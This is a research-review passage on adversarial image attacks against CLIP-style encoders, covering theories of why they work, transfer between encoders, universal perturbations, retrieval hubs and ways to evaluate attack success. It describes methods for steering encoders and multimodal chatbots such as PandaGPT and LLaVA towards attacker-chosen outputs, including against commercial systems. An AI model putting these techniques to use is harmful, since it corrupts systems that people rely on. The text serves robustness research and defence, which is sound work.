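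Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers whose robust accuracy (the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack) ranged from 0% to above 70%. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 in the undefended network to about 250 in the most robust ones. The squared distance from random noise to the matching set was near zero where the dimension was highest and about 600 where it was lowest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter, so the pattern holds for them too.

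The samples also changed. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140. Another network, with 43% robust accuracy, still produced only noise, and its ratios were between about 1,400 and 3,000.

These were ordinary classifiers with fixed labels, not CLIP, and the comparison is correlational. Most robust networks get their robustness from training on attacked images, which could lower the dimension and increase the distance without either causing the other. The sampling method also links the two measurements. If the optimiser has to make large changes, the samples end up far from their starting noise and may share visible structure, which lowers the participation ratio. Testing for causation would require lowering the dimension in some other way and then attacking the network.

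### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described the gap between image and text embeddings in *Mind the Gap*. They ran 5,000 photographs and their captions through CLIP and found that the image embeddings and text embeddings did not overlap. The average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, in a space where every embedding has length 1.

*Mind the Gap* traces the gap between image and text embeddings partly to the state of the encoders before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average cosine between the embeddings of any two inputs was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so the embeddings of two separate encoders start out apart. The cones are wider after training but don't disappear. In trained CLIP, the average cosine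 was 0.47 between any two images and 0.51 between any two texts. Two unrelated photographs are typically closer to each other than a photograph is to its own description.

The gap between image and text embeddings helps explain why an optimised image can outscore a real photograph. Photographs score only about 0.3 with matching text because they all lie in the image region, some distance from the texts. An optimised image can leave that region and score higher than any photograph. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the gap also allowed their images to match many titles at once. But the gap does not explain why small pixel changes can move an embedding so far.

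### Why training leaves the gap in place

Training doesn't close the gap between image and text embeddings, even though CLIP's loss is lowest when matching embeddings coincide. Chowers and colleagues explain why in two stages. They assume that the embeddings start as two tight, well-separated clusters, as they do in untrained CLIP.

In the first stage, each cluster flattens along the line between them. Every image divides a total softmax share of 1 among all the captions. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the shares that caption i gets from all the images, which averages 1. Let G be the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, τ the temperature, and hᵢ how far caption i lies in front of the average caption, towards the images (negative if it lies behind). Then

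$$S_i-1\approx\frac{2\,G\,h_i}{\tau}.$$

A caption slightly closer to the images than the other captions are has a total Sᵢ above 1, and one slightly farther away has a total below 1. The pull from a caption's own image has a fixed weight, while the push from all the images grows with Sᵢ. The closer captions therefore move away from the images and the farther ones move toward them, until all the captions are equally close. The same happens to the images.

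In the second stage, the gap stays the same. All captions now share one position along the line between the clusters, and all images share another. If every Sᵢ is also 1, the pull and push along that line cancel exactly. Training keeps aligning images with their captions in every other direction, and ends with the same gap vector between each image and its caption. This vector is at right angles to the variation within each group, so it doesn't affect which caption is nearest.

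The proof requires each Sᵢ to equal 1 throughout the second stage. In the simulations, this was only approximately true, and only later in training. The simulations also moved the embeddings directly, whereas real training moves them by changing the encoders' weights.

There is good evidence that the loss can also create a gap where almost none existed. Liang and colleagues trained one model from a normal random start and another whose text embeddings they had first rotated onto the image embeddings. During training, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated model and from 1.19 to 1.30 in the normal one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap even without differences in data or starting weights, and proposes the name "contrastive gap".

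Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, isolated the effect with handwritten digits. They trained two encoders with the same design and starting weights to match altered copies of the same digit. A gap of 0.75 appeared at a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, but the gap was only about 0.07 at temperatures of 0.09 and above.

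Their explanation is that some pairs are too hard to match correctly. At low temperature, each such error costs approximately

$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau},$$

where aᵢᵢ is the cosine of the true pair and the maximum is over all candidates. The encoders can reduce this cost without correcting any errors, by making all the cosines more alike. Packing the texts into a tight cluster away from the images does this. Liang and colleagues found something similar in a small simulation, where the force that kept the groups apart vanished once they removed the mismatched pairs.

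Chowers and colleagues explain how an existing gap survives, and Mager and colleagues explain how one can appear. Both explanations may apply to CLIP, because it starts with a gap and trains at a low temperature. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) surveys other proposed causes, including too little training and captions that carry less information than their images. Chowers and colleagues argue against the caption explanation with a simple example. When two images share one caption, the loss is still lowest when all three embeddings are at the same point.

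### What closing the gap does

Chowers and colleagues also give a way to close the gap in a trained encoder without retraining it. They take the vector from the average text embedding to the average image embedding and remove any part that lies along the variation among the texts. Then they add what remains to every text embedding. This shift is at right angles to the differences between texts, so it changes an image's squared distance to every text by the same amount. Each image's nearest text therefore stays the same, and so does accuracy.

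They prove that the shift makes nearest neighbours more stable when random noise disturbs the text embeddings. Suppose an image is being matched to one of two texts, and let y be its embedding measured from the midpoint between them. The margin by which one text is nearer than the other depends on w·y, where w is the difference between the two text embeddings. Independent noise of variance σ² in each entry of the text embeddings adds a random term with variance 2σ²‖y‖² to this margin. Closing the gap leaves w·y unchanged but shortens y, which reduces the effect of the noise.

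Their experiments used Gaussian noise on text embeddings, rounding of embeddings to a few levels, and rephrased answers in a visual question-answering test. Closing the gap helped in all three cases. Rephrasing is a weakness of these models. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, found that even a full stop at the end of a query can change which images rank highest.

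But none of these experiments involved pixels that an attacker had optimised, and the proof that accuracy stays the same implies that the shift would not help against them. The nearest text stays the same for every possible image embedding, including that of an attacked image. If a pixel change turns "cat" into "dog" before the shift, it does so afterwards as well. (This assumes that the system picks the nearest text. The shift does change the scores themselves, so a fixed threshold could give a different answer.)

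Retraining could have a different effect, because it changes how the encoder responds to pixels. Mager and colleagues changed the loss so that images also compete with other images, and texts with other texts. The encoders can no longer lower this loss by moving images and texts apart. With 1% mixing, a fine-tuned CLIP model had a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.88 under the usual loss. It ranked the correct caption first for almost the same share of images, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 54.0%, compared with 51.9% under the usual loss. Raising the temperature to 0.70 also removed the gap, but left ImageNet accuracy at 15.5%. Mager and colleagues did not test attacks on any of these models.

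*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) comes closest to a test with attacked pixels. It reports better accuracy under attack after projecting image embeddings onto a space defined by the texts. The method also aligns image and text embeddings in other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to a smaller gap alone.

### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that attacks work because networks use real patterns in the data that people overlook. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

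$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. An example could be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of frogs. It helps a network recognise frogs, but an attacker can add it to a photograph of an airplane without anyone noticing.

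To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels all looked wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture of an airplane might be labeled "automobile", for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the network should have done no better than chance (10%).

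| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on nine animal groups from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence, despite its lower accuracy. In that row, every airplane gets the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible airplane would mislabel every real airplane. The trained network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something true about the classes from the alterations.

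On this view, CLIP's training rewards any pattern that helps pick out the right caption, whether or not people can see it, and the attack adds patterns that go with the target text. This would also explain why an attack on one encoder might work on others, since different networks trained on similar data could learn the same patterns.

This may not hold for CLIP, because the experiment used classifiers trained on labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such non-robust features with other kinds of training, including SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses only images. With SimCLR, the non-robust features gave 43.3% of the accuracy reached with normal images on CIFAR-10, and 7.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Features from a robust network gave 79.1% and 77.5%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied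 to one way of training. CLIP may have its own shortcuts, which may not include those a classifier uses.

Li and colleagues also question whether the data alone causes the problem. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set containing mainly robust features, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. When Li and colleagues repeated this with a stronger set of attacks at 4/255, robust accuracy was 3.5% for a classifier and 0.2% for SimCLR.

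Some attacks use no predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues mention attacked images by Preetum Nakkiran that do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), however, suggests that many other hidden features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

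### Which observations would separate the explanations

In all three explanations, the weakness comes from training, not from anything special about the picture or the text. Training rewards an encoder for ranking the right caption above the others on ordinary images, but it does not require small pixel changes to have small effects. This fits the finding that pictures are harder to move towards a chosen text when the CLIP model has been adversarially fine-tuned.

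The modality gap is the weakest candidate for a general cause. Salvatore and colleagues found a participation ratio above 130,000 and a robust accuracy of 0% in a standard ResNet-50 classifier, which has no text encoder and so no gap between images and texts. The gap could still make CLIP more vulnerable. One could test this by fine-tuning two copies of CLIP, one with the usual loss and one with the loss of Mager and colleagues, then attacking both with the same budget and counting changed labels, since the two models' cosines are on different scales. If the copy with the small gap is just as easy to fool, the gap contributes little to CLIP's vulnerability.

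The gibberish prompt is hard to explain with hidden predictive features. Presumably no training image came with that caption, so no pattern could have predicted it, yet CLIP's score for it can reach 0.6. One plausible explanation is that a mixture of patterns learned from real captions can push an image towards the gibberish's embedding. But then a high score for a text does not require any pattern that goes with that text.

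The dimension study, by contrast, describes the weakness more than it explains it. Saying that almost every picture has a matching image close by is nearly the same as saying that attacks succeed. The study leaves open why training produces such a set of matching images, and hidden features could be part of the answer. Salvatore and colleagues object that hidden features alone would not explain why the whole matching set shrinks in robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues had argued earlier that the high dimension of images cannot be the full cause, since people can train fairly robust classifiers on the same images. That argument does not apply to the dimension study, which attributes the weakness to the dimension of the network's matching set, because training can change that dimension.

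The most direct way to decide between these two explanations would be to repeat the relabelling experiment on CLIP. A researcher would alter photographs to match captions they don't depict, train a new contrastive encoder only on those mismatched pairs, and test it on ordinary photographs. Accuracy well above chance would mean that the attack adds patterns that really go with the target text. If accuracy were no better than chance, the attack would be exploiting quirks of the original encoder, which would count against hidden features as the explanation for CLIP.

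## Do optimised images carry over to other encoders, tasks and texts?

An optimised image can cause errors in every task that uses the same encoder, and usually in closely related encoders. Unrelated encoders are harder to attack, especially when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Attackers can also make one image match thousands of texts, or find a single pattern of pixel changes that works on almost any photograph.

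### One image, several tasks

The main experiment on this question comes from *Adversarial Illusions*, the paper with the altered Magritte painting. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, a similar encoder for images, texts and sounds. ImageBind builds on a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder, and AudioCLIP builds on one with a ResNet-50. They took 100 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random target label, and minimised the alignment loss with 7,500 steps of PGD.

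| Images | ImageBind: label chosen | ImageBind: cosine | AudioCLIP: label chosen | AudioCLIP: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with their true label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Altered by up to 1/255, with the target label | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Altered by up to 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Altered by up to 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

Both encoders assigned the altered images their false labels more often than they assigned the originals their true labels. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 17°, while the 100-step attack on CLIP described earlier reached only 51°. These attacks used different encoders, but the number of steps also matters. With 200 steps at 16/255, the cosine on ImageBind was 0.77, so short attacks understate how close an image can get to a text.

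The altered images also worked against BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. A separate image classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the pictures generated from altered images. It recognised the right subject in only 42% of the pictures generated from the unaltered photographs.

When applied directly to the altered photographs, the same classifier labelled 77% correctly, compared with 85% before the attack, and gave none the attacker's label. This classifier has its own image encoder, so pixel changes that completely misled ImageBind had little effect on it.

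For text generation, the researchers aligned thermal images of street scenes with the sentence "A criminal with a gun". They asked PandaGPT, a chatbot that uses ImageBind, what the images showed. About two-thirds of its answers described something unsafe (the paper gives both 64% and 68%). None of its answers about the unaltered images did.

Sounds are vulnerable too. With a moderate budget, at least 99% of altered recordings matched the chosen label or caption in both encoders. ImageBind's training never paired sounds with texts, so the attack works even between types of input that the encoder learned to connect only through images.

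Ordinary image processing can stop optimised images from working. JPEG compression cut the success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG compression in the optimisation, 88% of the new images for ImageBind and 94% for AudioCLIP still worked after compression.

### Transfer between related and unrelated encoders

A surrogate is the encoder that stands in for the real target in a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer attacks with ImageBind, AudioCLIP and two OpenCLIP models, using 300 steps at 16/255. The table gives the share of images that received the target label.

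| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

With a single surrogate, the attack worked almost every time when the surrogate and target had the same design, and almost never when they didn't. Optimising on both OpenCLIP models together produced images that worked on all four. But this pair includes a model closely related to each target, so the result doesn't show transfer to an unfamiliar design. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the images did not transfer to the finished model.

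The first-order sum from the earlier account of PGD helps explain this. A pixel change that follows the sign of the surrogate's gradient helps on another encoder only if that encoder's gradient has the same sign there. If all gradient entries are equally large and the signs agree for a share p of the pixel values, then

$$\Delta\cos_{\text{other}}\approx(2p-1)\,\Delta\cos_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

In the earlier example, a change of 4/255 moved the cosine by 0.24 on the attacked encoder. If another encoder's gradient signs match the attacked encoder's for 55% of the pixel values, its cosine moves by 0.024. At 60% it moves by 0.048, about the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the classification example. At 50% the contributions cancel, as they do with random noise.

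An attack on several surrogates minimises their average loss:

$$L(\delta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1-\cos\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,y_k\big)\Big),$$

where each encoder fₖ has its own embedding yₖ of the target text. Averaging keeps the part of the gradient that the encoders share and shrinks the parts specific to each. Suppose, for illustration, that every encoder's gradient is a shared part plus an unrelated part three times as long. The cosine between the attack's average gradient and a new encoder's gradient is then 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.25 with 16 and 0.30 with 64. If all the surrogates have the same design, however, averaging also keeps whatever is specific to that design.

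Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, tried to measure the part of an attack that is specific to the surrogate. They ran an untargeted attack on their surrogate, CLIP's transformer version, starting from a photograph, random noise, or the average of all images in a dataset, and added each resulting change to the photograph. All three changes fooled the surrogate. Compared with the change made from the photograph, the changes from noise and the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text in shared layers, but transferred better to CLIP's ResNet version.

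Noise and an average image contain almost nothing recognisable, so the surrogate model's gradient on them mostly reflects the model itself. Yu and colleagues use such a gradient, r, to correct the main gradient, g. If r and g point partly in the same direction, they remove the component of g along r. They report that this improves untargeted transfer, especially to models with a different design.

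### Searching without gradients

A query attack needs no surrogate. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a random search that changes the pixels in a randomly placed square, submits the image, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on. The encoder's outputs are enough to compute the loss, which is

$$L=-c_T+\log\sum_{j\in N}e^{c_j},$$

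where c_T is the cosine with the target text and N is a set of other labels that don't describe the picture. (This follows the paper's description; its printed equation has a minus sign before the logarithm.) The second term lowers the scores of the competing labels, as the cross-entropy loss does.

At 16/255, the search succeeded for 98% of images on ImageBind, after about 19,000 queries on average, and for all images on AudioCLIP, after about 4,100. Each search stopped once the target label won. The average cosine on ImageBind was then 0.26, slightly below the 0.29 of a genuine match, and BindDiffusion did not draw the target from any of these embeddings. When the search continued to 100,000 queries, the average cosine rose to 0.37 and BindDiffusion drew the target 38% of the time. An image that fools a classifier may therefore need a higher cosine to fool an image generator that uses the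 same encoder.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose weights are secret. Only 3% of the images optimised on open encoders worked on Titan without further changes. Random search alone succeeded for 30%, and starting it from the transferred images raised that to 42%. The queries cost a little over a dollar per image.

The test used only 50 images, so the gain from 30% to 42% is six more successes and could be partly due to chance. Still, the experiment shows that keeping an encoder's weights secret does not rule out a targeted attack.

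### One pixel change for many images

A universal perturbation is one pattern of pixel changes that works on many images. The attacker finds it by optimising the average loss over a large collection of images, so that the pattern can't depend on the details of any one of them. Applying it takes no further optimisation.

AdvCLIP (2023), the first universal perturbation for CLIP, was meant for systems built on an encoder that the attacker also has. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on nine CLIP-style encoders and found that it lowered zero-shot accuracy by only about 3% on average. Perturbations from the paper's own method, X-Transfer, lowered it by up to 75.6% with a budget of 12/255. Both figures are for untargeted attacks and are percentages of the original accuracy.

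The improvement came mainly from using more surrogates:

| Encoders in the pool | Fall in accuracy on unseen encoders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

X-Transfer reduces computation by using only a few encoders from the pool at each step, favouring those that the current change fools least. With a pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all of them, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8. The selection rule adds little, since random selection from the same pool gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% with the rule.

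None of the nine test encoders were in the pool of 64, but the pool did include similar models. For example, it contained a SigLIP model, and the test used a smaller SigLIP model trained on the same dataset. The results therefore show strong transfer to new encoders similar to those in the pool, which is enough to threaten many real systems, but they don't show how well the images would transfer to a new kind of encoder.

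Many of these universal changes look to people like faint buildings mixed with nonsense text, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 99% of the altered images in one 100-class test as "ray" and 31% of altered scene photographs as "cheese factory". When Huang and colleagues used surrogates trained on aerial and satellite images, the patterns resembled such images. This fits the idea that encoders with similar training data learn similar hidden features, but other explanations are possible.

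In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the untargeted transfer of attacks that alter both an image and its caption. The usual method changes the caption, then the image, then the caption again. They dropped the last step, which they argue ties the attack too closely to the surrogate, and changed how the other two steps choose words. On one standard retrieval test, their method improved transfer by 8% to 15% over the best earlier method and took about 36% of the time.

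### Targeted transfer

X-Transfer also has a targeted version, which pulls every image towards one text. Huang and colleagues added the target text to each dataset's list of labels and counted a success whenever it scored highest for an image. With 64 surrogates, the average success rate over ten target texts and nine unseen encoders was 80.4%.

That is higher than the untargeted figure of 75.6%, but the targeted rate is the share of images that get the target label, whereas the untargeted rate is a relative fall in accuracy. The targeted rate also depends on the competing labels. It was 100% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 57.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000.

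Image search was a harder test than classification. When Huang and colleagues searched 3,900 images for the target text, the altered image ranked 167th on average. A few very low rankings may account for much of that average. But to rank first in a search, the altered image has to match the target text better than every other image does, whereas classification only requires it to match the target better than it matches the other labels.

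The targeted image changes also affected chatbots that use CLIP-style encoders, though the chatbots' descriptions often matched the target text only loosely. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a city skyline as "A shark is flying over a city." When the target was a threat to destroy all of someone's belongings, it described a city with luggage and bags.

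In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network that takes the CLIP embedding of a target picture and directly outputs pixel changes of up to 16/255, which the attacker can add to any photograph. On ViT-L/14, which was not among the surrogates, the altered photograph's best-matching caption belonged to the target picture in 12.0% of cases, and at least one of its top ten captions did in 47.4%. A 2023 method placed one of the target's captions first in 0.2% to 0.4% of cases.

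They also tested 100 target pictures on two commercial chatbots, asking whether each target's caption was highly, partially or not relevant to the altered photograph. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated 31% of the captions at least partially relevant, and GPT-4o mini rated 38%. This criterion is lenient, but the rates for images from the 2023 method were only 0% to 2%. Newer models have replaced both chatbots, so the rates may not apply to current products.

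A stricter test gave much lower rates. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) used AnyAttack's network to hide attacks aimed at chosen phrases, and compared 6,615 pairs of chatbot answers with and without the attack. The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, but only 0.756% contained anything related to the target phrase, and only two answers repeated it. The target phrase appeared so rarely partly because passing the attack through the network loses much of the exact wording.

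### One image for many texts

Freiberger and colleagues reversed the universal approach and looked for one image that matches many captions, which they call a CLIPMasterPrint. Their objective is

$$L(x)=-\min_{k}\cos\big(f(x),\,y_k\big),$$

where the yₖ are the embeddings of the target captions. Only the worst-matching caption counts. With an average instead, the optimiser could raise the scores of a few easy captions and neglect the rest. Here, each step improves the caption that is furthest behind, until another caption takes its place.

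Of the three ways they minimised this loss, gradient descent from random noise gave the highest scores, but the images looked like noise. PGD with a budget of 15/255 kept an existing picture recognisable, though with visible artefacts. Budgets of 10/255 or less worked poorly, so matching many captions seems to take a larger change than matching one.

The remaining method needs only CLIP's scores. It searches over inputs to an image decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. For a 336×336 image, this reduces the search from 338,688 pixel values to 7,056 numbers. Each round tries about 31 variations and moves towards those that score best. After 18,000 rounds, or more than half a million scored images, the resulting image scored 0.32 to 0.38 for the ten artwork titles mentioned earlier, about as high as the real artworks or higher.

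Freiberger and colleagues then made images for 25 ImageNet classes and compared them with real photographs. The table shows how many of the photographs each image outscored when both were scored against the photograph's class name.

| Search method | The 25 target classes | The other 975 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from noise | 99.9% | 87.3% |
| Decoder search | 97.9% | 74.0% |
| PGD from a photograph | 99.8% | 88.6% |

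The images scored well even on classes they had not been optimised for. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that this was because many ImageNet classes are related, and tested this with words for kinds of dogs, vegetables, motor vehicles and musical instruments. They optimised an image for half the words in a group and scored it on the other half. With a few exceptions, the unused words scored only slightly lower. Fort's "frog" image, which also read as "toad", showed the same effect.

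Freiberger and colleagues tested whether the modality gap makes such images possible by moving all image and text embeddings towards each other. Narrowing the gap in this way weakened the attack but did not stop it. The existing images then outscored only 1% to 3% of the photographs for the target classes, but new images optimised for the changed model outscored 39% to 63%.

This is consistent with the proof by Chowers and colleagues that closing the gap leaves each image's nearest text unchanged. They compared different texts for one image, while Freiberger and colleagues compared different images for one text. Moving all images towards the texts probably helps ordinary photographs more than an optimised image that is already closer to the texts.

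### Adversarial hubs in image search

Hubs are items in a collection of embeddings that turn up in the results for many unrelated searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed how to create one deliberately. They average the embeddings of 100 sample searches and use PGD to alter an image so that its embedding moves towards that average.

One such image, made with a budget of 16/255, ranked first for about 21,000 of 25,000 caption searches on ImageBind over a standard collection of 5,000 photographs. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102. The share of searches with a correct photograph in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with one in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one added image pushes each of the others down by at most one place.

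The average works well as a target because the texts lie close together. If many unit vectors have an average cosine of c with one another, their average cosine with the centre of the group is √c. For ImageBind's captions, c is about 0.22, which predicts 0.47, and the researchers measured 0.454. The optimised image reached an average cosine of 0.392 with all the captions, compared with 0.311 between real photographs and their own captions, so it scored higher than the right photograph for most captions. In CLIP, where the modality-gap study found an average cosine of 0.51 between texts, an image at the centre would have an average cosine of about 0.71 with them.

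Image queries are harder to attack than text queries because the embeddings of photographs are already close to one another. In a bird-photo test on ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of searches, although it ranked in the top ten for 87.7%.

A hub can also target a single topic. The researchers grouped the captions by similarity and made hubs for particular groups. These hubs came first for 100% of the searches in their group and 8.6% of unrelated ones. Hubs made for captions containing a particular word came first for 28.6% of their target searches, but only 0.2% of others.

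When the attacker had no access to the target encoder, success again depended on related surrogates. Hubs optimised on three encoders came first in about 76% of searches on a fourth when the fourth was ImageBind or OpenCLIP's transformer model. On AudioCLIP and the ResNet-50 model, they came first in 0.2% or less, even though each was among the surrogates for the other. In *Adversarial Illusions*, images optimised on either AudioCLIP or the ResNet-50 model got the target label on the other about 90% of the time. A hub has a harder task, because it must outscore thousands of photographs for thousands of captions. Query attacks also had little success, with hubs coming first in 0.7% to 5.0% of searches after 100,000 queries.

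The attacker also needs to guess what people will search for. The hub came first for 85.1% of searches when Zhang and colleagues used sample captions from the photo collection, 35.8% when they used captions from a video dataset, and 4.8% when they used descriptions of birds.

Search systems can lower the scores of images that rank highly for many typical searches. This correction reduced the general hub's first-place rate from 85.1% to zero, but the hubs for groups of similar captions still came first for 95.3% of their target searches. A hub that appears only for one topic ranks highly in few typical searches, so the correction barely affects it.

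## What does a high similarity score prove?

An attacked image scores highly against its target text because the attacker optimised the image for that score. The encoder that supplied the gradients also computes the score, so the score rises whether or not another model or a person could find the target in the image. It is therefore circular to use the score as evidence that the image contains the target.

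### What the score means on ordinary images

On photographs that nobody has optimised, the cosine is useful evidence. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used it to measure how well a caption fits an image:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos,\,0).$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because cosines from CLIP ViT-B/32 usually run from about 0 to 0.4, and this stretches them to a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers took 250 personal photographs that they had never posted online and chose the better of two machine-written captions for each. CLIPScore agreed with the majority choice 86% of the time. In another test, where one caption had a wrong noun such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the correct caption scored higher in 87% of cases.

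The score is less reliable for details. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored bird photographs against the names of body parts such as "beak" or "tail". The average score was 15.58 when the part was in the picture and 15.61 when it wasn't. It was 12.73 for birds of another kind, chosen because they lacked the part. CLIP had apparently linked the part to the kind of bird, whether or not the part was visible.

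Neither test's conditions cover optimised images. Yang and Zhou's 20-step attack on ordinary CLIP reached an average cosine similarity of 0.43 at 4/255. That is equivalent to a CLIPScore of about 1.07, which is above the scale's intended maximum of 1.

### Five levels of evidence

Yang and Zhou separate five claims that papers on these attacks often run together:

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
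|---|---|---|
| L0 | The attacker chose a definite target | An entry for it in a catalogue of concepts, such as WordNet |
| L1 | The attacked encoder matches the image to the target | The cosine |
| L2 | An independent model recognises the target | Classifiers tested on real pictures of the target |
| L3 | The error reaches a larger system | That system's captions, answers or search results |
| L4 | People see the target | A study with human viewers, planned in advance |

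Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, and an attack that fails at one level can still succeed at a later one. In *Adversarial Illusions*, for example, a separate classifier never gave the altered photographs the attacker's label (L2), but an image generator often drew the target from them (L3).

A high cosine similarity establishes only level L1. Yang and Zhou object to papers that call such a result "semantic" without evidence from a higher level. Their own experiments cover L1 and L2.

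### Measuring the target with another model

Their main judge is a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labelled classes. It has no text encoder, and its design and training differ from those of the CLIP models under attack. For each image, it gives every class c a raw score z_c. The margin of the target class T over the other 999 is

$$m_T=z_T-\log\Big(\frac{1}{999}\sum_{c\neq T}e^{z_c}\Big).$$

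This is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives the target, plus a constant. The attack changes the margin by D_T, the value after the attack minus the value before. Distortion alone might raise the margins of many classes, so Yang and Zhou subtract the average change for 16 other labels, picked at random for each image:

$$S=D_T-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{T'}D_{T'}.$$

S is zero if the attack helped the target no more than it helped the random labels. To find out what counts as a large value, the researchers blended source photographs with real photographs of the target. S rose steadily as the real target's share of the blend went from 25% to 100%. Before running the main attacks, they set their reference level at 5.371, the average for half-and-half blends.

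A value of 5.371 means that the target's odds grew about 215 times as much as those of a typical random label. The target may still be far from first place, since a class that is absent from a photograph can start with odds of one in a million. On a separate set of half-and-half blends, the share of images with the target in the judge's top five rose by only 32 percentage points. The reference level therefore represents a real but diluted target, and Yang and Zhou do not claim that it is the point at which an attack becomes useful.

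### Six encoders under the same attack

The first of the two main studies compared ordinary CLIP with FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Each row of the table averages results over 300 image-target pairs.

| Encoder | Budget | Cosine with target | Independent evidence (S) | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.3% |
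| Ordinary CLIP | 16/255 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 64/255 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.7% |
| FARE | 16/255 | 0.35 | 2.44 | 8.0% |
| FARE | 64/255 | 0.38 | 3.40 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 16/255 | 0.28 | 3.16 | 12.3% |
| TeCoA | 64/255 | 0.32 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

At 4/255, ordinary CLIP's cosine similarity was already high, but the target reached the judge's top five labels for only one of 300 images, slightly less often than if five labels had been drawn at random from the judge's 1,000. Even at 64/255, which lets a pixel value move by a quarter of its full range, the target reached the top five for only four images. For TeCoA at the same budget, it did so for 88 images, although TeCoA's cosine similarity was much lower.

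The second study attacked these three encoders again and added three more. PMG and TRADES, two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, reached 4.90 and 4.30 at 64/255. SigLIP, which was not adversarially fine-tuned, reached 0.35. In all eight planned comparisons at 16/255 and 64/255, the fine-tuned encoder produced more independent evidence than ordinary CLIP, by 1.8 to 4.5 units. A second judge, a transformer trained on ImageNet, gave the same order at those two budgets. At 4/255, all six encoders stayed below 0.4.

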